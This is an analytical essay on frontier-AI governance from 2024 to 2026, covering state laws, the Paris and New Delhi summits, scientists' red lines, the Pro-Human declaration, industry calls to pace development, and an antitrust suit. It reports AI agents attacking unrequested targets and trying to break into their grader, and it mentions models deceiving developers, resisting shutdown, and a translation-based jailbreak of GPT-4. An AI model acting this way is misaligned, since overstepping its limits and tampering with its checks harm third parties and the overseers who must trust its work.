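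*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, has evidence both that voluntary pledges prepared the way for these laws and that the pledges let companies write them. It compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, finds that all of them include a safety framework, and calls this a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". The strictest American bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law".

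California's history supports the suspicion that companies had a large say. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy industry lobbying. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, returned with SB 53, which had no such provision. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the final vote. Anthropic published its own model for legislation while they were debating. Critics considered the result too weak. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The largest fine for a single violation is only 0.2% of the revenue at which the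 stricter duties begin.

SB 1047 already required a safety protocol when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before Seoul, so legislators didn't get the idea from the summit. But the pledges did change the argument about whether requiring one was practical. By the time SB 53 came to a vote, twelve companies had published frameworks, so they could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. In the law's findings, legislators described the frameworks as an industry best practice and added that not every developer had reported consistently. They also required things that companies had not promised in Seoul, including deadlines for reporting serious incidents and protection for employees who report dangers.

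The European case is stronger evidence that pledges need not limit the law. The EU had agreed on its AI Act before the Seoul summit, and the Act's code of practice calls for measurable thresholds and outside evaluators, which most companies' frameworks lacked. Companies helped draft the code, but they were negotiating how to comply with an existing law.

Companies appear to have supplied most of the content of the American laws, and legislators the penalties. This arrangement was useful, but it left companies in control of the most important decision, when to stop. Later laws have begun to go further. From January 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits by an independent firm, a duty that California had dropped. The auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, including its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,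 Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give the federal government the power to block dangerous models. None has passed. Under any of them, a company could have to stop even if it had deleted its promise to pause.

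## Paris, New Delhi and the gatherings outside the summits, 2024 to 2026

The companies' safety frameworks were due at the Paris summit, but most of the summit dealt with other subjects. France held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. Over the following year, the summits drew much larger crowds and placed lighter demands on AI developers. Scientists, a Chinese industry body and campaign groups also held separate meetings, some of which produced stricter texts than any summit had.

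### Paris

More than a thousand people went to the Paris summit, compared with about 150 at Bletchley Park. They came from over 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) describes a range of guests from presidents and prime ministers to artists and members of civil society. The French had therefore dealt with part of the complaint about the guest list at Bletchley. The heads of the leading developers also attended.

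The statement deals with access to AI in poorer countries, AI's effects on work, and the energy it uses. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (quoted in DW, 2025). "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in that list, and the text contains no test, threshold or new duty for developers. Like the earlier summit texts, it leaves out military AI.

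CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the summit's statement, though other counts are slightly lower. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

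Vance also argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Critics of Bletchley had made the same argument about regulatory capture to push for stricter rules on present harms, whereas Vance wanted fewer rules of any kind. It was an odd objection to the Paris statement, which contained nothing that could keep a small competitor out of the market, though it is a fair question to ask about a particular bill.

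Developers differed in their responses to the Paris summit. Just before it, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in *Le Monde* that Europe should let developers get on with their work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to address the security risks of AI and the speed of its progress. Yoshua Bengio was also disappointed that governments had not taken those risks more seriously. A simple theory of capture is hard to reconcile with a developer asking for more discussion of danger than governments wanted. Anthropic does market itself on safety, but so little came out of Paris that it is hard to see what commercial advantage Amodei was defending.

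The host's interests explain the agenda better. France wanted its own AI industry and, according to CSIS, received investment pledges of more than €109 billion. Even if nobody lobbies it, a government that hopes companies will build data centres on its territory has a reason not to spend two days questioning them about catastrophic risks.

### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports about 600,000 in-person attendees and delegations from more than 100 countries. The summit was also a trade exhibition and most attendees were visitors, so the figure does not show how many people discussed policy. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and 22 heads of state or government attended.

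Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted how often each summit's declaration refers to "AI safety".

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Who endorsed the declaration | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | A small group of mostly rich countries and the EU | China, India, Brazil |
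| Paris, 2025 | 6 | About 60 countries and blocs | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | About 90 countries and organisations | None among the major AI powers |

Counting a phrase is a crude method, and the New Delhi declaration does use "secure" and "trusted" instead. Singh and colleagues regard the change as a sign that the discussion has matured. But security usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system, whereas a model that deceives its developers with no attacker involved is a safety problem. A government could do everything the declaration recommends about security without noticing such a problem.

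The terms that endorsers had to accept help explain the last column. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes the text as nonbinding, thin on operational detail, and evasive about a few companies and countries controlling most of the computing power. The United States endorsed it in the same week that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said "we totally reject global governance of AI". China also endorsed it, although almost nobody from China attended because the summit coincided with Chinese New Year.

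Participants still discussed safety at the summit. One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI and proposed a shared collection of testing tools for developing countries. The Partnership on AI held an official event on monitoring AI agents, with speakers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind and closing remarks from the head of the Frontier Model Forum. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people were discussing loss of control and other dangers in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this was reflected in the official outcome.

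The summit was more successful for business. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. OpenAI became the first customer of a large Indian data centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru and said India was now its second-largest market. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

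### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. They included Amazon and, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw introduced "two significant commitments" at the ceremony but read out four, the last three of which were versions of one another. He called the company heads to the stage by their first names, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined them.

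The first commitment is to publish statistics about how people use AI. A company can sample conversations, remove identifying details, sort the conversations by task, and report the share spent on each task, such as writing code or doing homework. If the share spent on bookkeeping doubled in a year, a labour ministry would have an early hint that bookkeeping jobs were changing. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, adds that companies may share the data directly or through international collaborations.

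The second is to test models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than translating an English test. Tuberculosis is common in India and rare in most of the West, so a translated set of medical questions may not test a model's advice about it. The paper recommends having local experts write the questions, and points to a set of health tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with help from Indian community health workers.

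Neither commitment would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A developer that found its new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon could still release it, publish its usage statistics, test it in Hindi and Swahili, and keep both commitments in full. The statistics would not reveal the misuse. If people held 100 million conversations a day with the model and one in a million was about building a weapon, those 100 conversations would make up 0.0001% of the total and be counted in a category such as "science". According to TIME's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, the commitments do not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

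The second commitment could have been a safety measure, because models' safeguards are often weaker outside English. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got GPT-4 to comply 79% of the time, while it refused nearly all the same requests in English. A promise to test safeguards in every language a company supports would have addressed this weakness, but the signatories promised to test whether their models work well and did not say whether they would also test what the models refuse.

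Supporters think such criticism defines responsibility too narrowly. They argue that in the next few years, AI is most likely to harm most of the world's people by giving them worse medical or legal advice than it gives Americans, or by changing their jobs before anyone has measured the change. Singh and colleagues argue that spreading the benefits of AI is a legitimate basis for international cooperation and shouldn't have to wait for governments to settle questions about safety. Bhatia and colleagues call the multilingual pledge a massive step forward and credit it to years of work by language researchers and civil society groups. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has worried about catastrophic risk longer than most, was glad there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

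The argument is right that a company is responsible for the harm when its model gives bad advice in Bengali, and Bletchley offered little to the person who took that advice. But this doesn't explain why the new promises had to replace the old ones. The thirteen companies could have promised to publish usage statistics and also repeated what several of them had signed in Seoul. India had good reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but the summit would have been better if it had also kept the earlier promises.

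The commitments also required little of the companies, which is probably why so many rivals could sign them together. Anthropic had been publishing statistics on the use of its models since February 2025. OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT's users that September and a test of Indian languages and culture that November. Improving a model's Hindi also makes it a better product in a market all these companies want. In terms of the earlier model of promises, the gain from breaking these commitments, *g*, was close to zero or even negative, so the companies would have done much of this without promising it.

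The second promise might require real effort from companies in smaller languages, but its wording is loose there. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies remain free to choose their tools and methods. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in ten large languages and 50% in two small ones, its average is 87.5%, and a company that publishes only the average hides the failure the promise was meant to fix. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want detailed results published regularly, and independent evaluators whom the companies have not picked.

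The first promise has a deadline. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports that companies are to publish their insights by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a questionnaire for developers that began with the G7 countries. The deadline had not arrived by December 2026, so it was too early to say that any signatory had broken the promise. A check made at the deadline should count only what companies started or improved after February 2026.

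### Other hosts

While the summits moved away from dangerous models, other hosts took up the subject with different guests.

| Meeting | Host | Part the developers played | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Research institutes and nonprofits | Company heads joined some discussions | Five "red lines" for AI systems |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | A Chinese industry alliance | Seventeen Chinese companies signed | General promises on testing, staff, data and openness |
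| Singapore Conference on AI, April 2025 | Singapore's government | Their researchers took part | A list of research priorities |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July 2025 | China's government | Hundreds of companies exhibited | An action plan and a proposal for a new international body |
| Workshop on AI companions, November 2025 | Anthropic and Stanford University | One was a host, and its rivals were guests | No promises |

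Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the company pledges at the Seoul summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the others "conspicuously absent". In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' abilities and limits, and support research on frontier safety.

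Much of that list overlaps with the White House pledges, probably because testing, security and disclosure are things developers everywhere can agree to. The Chinese text lacked the two strongest parts of the Seoul commitments, thresholds for intolerable risk and a promise to halt. DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore sign it and still have no published safety framework in the middle of 2026. It is also harder to tell how voluntary the Chinese commitments are, because regulators there already require developers of public chatbots to register their models and pass security checks. A Chinese company risks more by ignoring an alliance backed by its ministry than an American company does by ignoring a publicly announced pledge.

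The World AI Conference, held every summer in Shanghai, is China's nearest equivalent to the New Delhi summit, combining an exhibition with diplomacy. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and the Chinese government published an action plan for global governance that covered safety as well as computing power and open-source models for developing countries. The proposal came days after the White House had published a plan aimed mainly at American dominance in AI, so China was presenting itself as the more generous partner. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, also gave a speech there about systems that might resist being switched off, a subject the Paris statement had left out.

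Hinton had come to Shanghai partly for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in England in October 2023 and brings together a few dozen senior Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, are regular participants. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on things no AI system should do. It should not:

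- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of the above

These limits are closer to usable rules than most of the Asilomar principles, because one can describe a test for a breach of each. They are still incomplete, since "unduly" and "substantially" need numbers. At later meetings in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists asked for ways to verify that countries and developers were respecting such limits.

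The scientists could be this strict because none of them had to give anything up. Nobody at the Beijing meeting promised, on a company's behalf, to stop work on a model that crossed a line. The dialogues can establish that American and Chinese experts agree on what makes a system dangerous. That removes one excuse for a race, the claim that the other side doesn't take the danger seriously, but only if the governments believe what their scientists tell them.

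On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Many of them were in the city for a large machine-learning conference. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from universities such as MIT and China's Tsinghua, and from government safety institutes. The resulting text, the Singapore Consensus, sorts the work into three stages. Researchers first need to measure what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. They then need methods for building systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Finally, they need ways to monitor and correct a system already in use, in case the first two stages fail.

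Like the open letter from Puerto Rico ten years earlier, this text contained no call to slow down, so developers could easily accept it. It is far more detailed than the letter, and its organisers looked for topics on which rivals gain by sharing, much as competing aircraft makers share information about crashes because one accident frightens passengers away from all of them. A test for dangerous biological knowledge is a good candidate, but a company would rather keep a method that makes its model both safer and more capable. The consensus came with no budget, so its effect depends on whether funders and companies use it when they choose what to fund.

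### A developer as host

In November 2025, Anthropic and Stanford held a workshop at the university, one of the few meetings in this history that a developer organised. Staff from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met academics and other experts for about eight hours to discuss people who treat chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. The meeting was closed to the public.

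The companies had pressing reasons to attend. That August the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots, and in October California passed a law on these chatbots. The participants discussed stepping in when a conversation turns harmful and checking users' ages more reliably. The organisers planned a white paper for early 2026, but the companies made no joint commitments.

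By Anthropic's own count, companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5% of conversations with its model Claude, so strict guidelines on them would have affected the company very little. Such guidelines would have affected Meta more, because Meta had built chatbot characters into its social networks. With no product of its own to protect, Anthropic could have been a fair host, or it could have been tempted to propose rules that mainly burdened its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because Anthropic published neither a guest list nor a record of the proposals. Meeting in private probably helped staff admit what had gone wrong with their own products, particularly with lawsuits pending. But parents whose children had been harmed had good reason to want a say in the discussion.

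### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Some of those parents got a say two months later, at a meeting from which the Future of Life Institute, the host, had excluded the large developers. About 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived. The participants included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and left-wing organisers.

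Emilia Javorsky of the Institute told Nguyen that leaving out the industry was "a very deliberate design choice". Javorsky had seen companies' views dominate other conferences because of their size and money. The exclusion was a large change for the Institute, which had put DeepMind's founders on its planning committee in 2015. Anthony Aguirre explained that former colleagues now ran major corporations that were racing one another and answering to shareholders.

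The exclusion was nearly complete. The participants' biographies published with the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the heads of two small AI firms and nobody from a large developer. There were less direct links, such as Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Institute who had led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Anyone could endorse the text once it was public, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 313 organisations and 908 individuals as signatories, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Months earlier, Suleyman had set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", while the declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories endorse only "the spirit" of the principles, so it is possible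 to sign and still run such a team.

The Institute had begun drafting before New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes several workshops, and one participant told Nguyen about a trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the text. The Institute wrote the preamble itself. According to *Keep the Future Human* (Richardson), an interfaith group's account, Aguirre opened the meeting with a speech against a "race to replace" human beings, a phrase that also appears in the preamble. Participants then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and freedom and privacy, which correspond closely to three of the declaration's five headings. They had real influence over the details, but the Institute had already chosen the framing.

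The Institute published the 33 principles on 4 March. Even the least popular had the support of 94% of the attendees, more than the 90% that the organisers had required at Asilomar. Comparing the two texts shows what the developers' absence changed:

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | New Orleans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Develop it only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Prohibit it until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
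| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures | Do not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously |
| Responsibility | Designers are "stakeholders" with a responsibility to shape the consequences | Legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |
| Children | Nothing specific | No exploiting children through emotional attachment, and tests for suicidal thinking before release |

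The newer principles are much more specific, and several could be put into a bill as written. Others are as vague as any from 2017, such as the demand that AI be "free from perverse private or authoritarian interests". The high level of agreement is less impressive because the Institute had picked people who were already unhappy with the AI companies, and none of them would have to carry out the principles. Developers, who had the most to lose, had no vote this time, so the text could include extensive demands on them, although it was not binding on any developer.

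The declaration was unusual because of who endorsed it. Union supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation. Religious supporters include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed as an individual. The campaign groups include Public Citizen, Parents RISE!, the Progressive Democrats of America, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

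Union support was more qualified than the list suggests. The Verge corrected its story because the AFL-CIO itself had not signed. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute attached a statement that supported the spirit of the principles but said that work must be central to the debate and that nobody should concede that AI is inevitable. It also asked for stronger collective bargaining, which the 33 principles don't mention. The biographies from New Orleans include only one person from a union body, compared with a dozen from the Future of Life Institute and many more from other groups that work on AI risk. At least seven religious organisations were represented.

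Even so, this was a change from Bletchley, where the AFL-CIO could only sign a letter of complaint from outside. The Future of Life Institute also needed these groups. For a decade, donors to the AI safety movement had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yet research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. The declaration addresses superintelligence alongside those worries. A teacher who cares mainly about chatbots and children can support it and so lend weight to a ban on superintelligence, which she may rarely think about. Coalition-building is a fairer description of this than borrowing other people's concerns, because the unions and churches knew what they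 were signing.

The declaration may not have reached these organisations' members. The president of the teachers' federation endorsed it, but that doesn't show that many of the federation's roughly 1.8 million members have read the text. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February and found that 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI. Respondents had to choose between opposing statements commissioned by the declaration's own sponsor, and few people will reject human control when the question includes no trade-off. A harder test would be to ask how much they would give up for it, such as cheaper services or a lead over China. The Institute also launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, including Iowa and Michigan, which is the part of the effort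 most likely to reach people outside these groups. Almost all the endorsing organisations are American, so people in the countries that the New Delhi summit had brought into the discussion had little part in the declaration.

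## The 2026 calls to slow development and the antitrust question

The large developers had no part in writing the New Orleans declaration, which called for a ban on superintelligence. Four months after its release, in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not yet ask for one. They were concerned because their companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

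Many of the signatories were senior figures, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

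Before the 2026 calls to slow development, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, which showed why someone might want such a scheme.

### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to break into the program that graded their work.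 The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Current models are much better to study. He believed an extra year or two of research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

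*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the endorsements came the same day. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". Musk's support surprised Berkowitz most. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he signed the 2023 letter.

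The heads of four rival companies reached a kind of agreement in public in nine hours, without anyone hosting a meeting, mostly through posts of a sentence or two. The posts made their views common knowledge but contained no deadline, measure of speed or promise to release anything later than planned.

The timing is also a reason for some caution about the endorsements. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. That could explain why the endorsements came so quickly, though it wouldn't make them insincere.

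Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane compared this work to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison justifies only part of what Amodei wanted, because airlines share reports of accidents and near misses but would break the law if they agreed to fly fewer planes.

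### What a company can do alone

Amodei has a three-step plan. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so, but he does not want to halt training.

| Step | Who has to act | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | Each company alone | Anthropic had started. Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same |
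| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Three companies were cooperating on safety. Amodei was still proposing limits on speed |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China | Governments | The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore promised to let outside evaluators watch them, but neither promise by itself committed the company to slowing down, which depended on the other two steps.

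Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Getting rival countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

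Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". The time they gain for safety research before China catches up equals their lead, whatever speed they slow to. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries are moving at the same speed. If the Americans slow to two-thirds of that speed, China catches up after 18 months, when the Americans have made 12 months of progress at their original speed. If they slow to half speed, China catches up after 12 months, when they have made six months of progress. In both cases, they gain six months for safety research.

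Coordination among democracies can therefore provide the "extra year or two" only if their lead is at least that long or China slows down too. This calculation is a little pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably lose some speed as well. Even so, the part of the plan most exposed to antitrust law would not be enough by itself.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

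In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed that the law require developers to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The new element in September was "ongoing, employee-like access", which would give evaluators desks, badges and company laptops and let them examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products.

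Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert and independent, meaning they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require the team to remove sensitive material from what it publishes.

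A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had answered "No" to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges objects that METR is too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

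In November METR published two reports that help test these objections. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have had good reason to leave that out, so Gyges's charge about independence looks too strong, at least in this case.

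The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less reassuring. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the first of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

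Anthropic's explanation is consistent with pacing, because a published shortcut would help everyone go faster. But the same explanation would justify hiding any valuable trade secret, and readers cannot tell whether Anthropic was pacing development or protecting a secret. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they affected METR's findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is better than saying nothing. In the earlier model of promises, close access raises *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach, but the public benefits only if the evaluator can report the breach in enough detail for others to act.

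Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn confidential. The larger difference is that they can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish. METR depends on the developer's goodwill, as does Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

The Asilomar principles of 2017 called for rival teams to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety, but did not mention competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow development, but it risks violating the Act if it agrees with competitors to do so.

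Courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, including those to fix prices or restrict output. For AI developers, improvement is a large part of the output. If four companies that each planned two new models a year agreed to release only one, their subscribers would pay the same price for half as many improvements. The US Justice Department has treated slower innovation as a restraint of trade before. In 1969 it sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

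Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A good motive does not necessarily save an agreement. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a code of ethics that forbade members to compete for work on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by claiming that competition was dangerous.

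Amodei's argument for limits on speed is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. He thinks commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, so competitors should agree to compete less on speed. AI may be far more dangerous than a badly designed bridge, but the court did not decide the 1978 case on the size of the danger.

Cooperation on safety takes many forms, and most are easier to defend. No court has ruled on agreements like these between AI developers, so the risks in the table are rough estimates.

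| What rivals agree to do | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks and attacks | Very little, and every product becomes safer | Low |
| Use a common safety test, while each company decides when to release | Small, unless the test is designed to exclude someone | Fairly low |
| Release nothing until it passes the common test | Some products arrive later | Higher, especially if the delay is longer than safety requires |
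| Limit how fast their models may improve | Ends competition over something customers pay for | Highest |

Most of the earlier meetings tried to get all the rivals to make the same promise at once. Slowing down is the promise that requires the greatest sacrifice and most needs a mutual agreement, but section 1 of the Sherman Act makes such an agreement legally risky.

### The suit against the four companies

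On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as the people the alleged agreement might have harmed. The plaintiffs want to make the case a class action on behalf of other users too.

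The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also argue from the order of events that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the cooperation had begun.

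They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. This is sensible, because after the 1978 decision the companies' sincerity would not be much of a defence, and it would be hard to disprove.

The case has several weak points. Section 1 requires an agreement, and "Dario is right" is an opinion about an essay. A court would want some sign that each company had committed to a shared plan, and Hassabis explicitly left the details open. The strongest evidence is Lehane's disclosure, since it concerns conduct and not just opinions. But Lehane described cooperation on safety, which can mean exchanging warnings about attacks without limiting the speed of development. Similarly, ABC News reports Altman as saying that OpenAI did not need an exemption before addressing AI safety, not that it could coordinate a slowdown without one.

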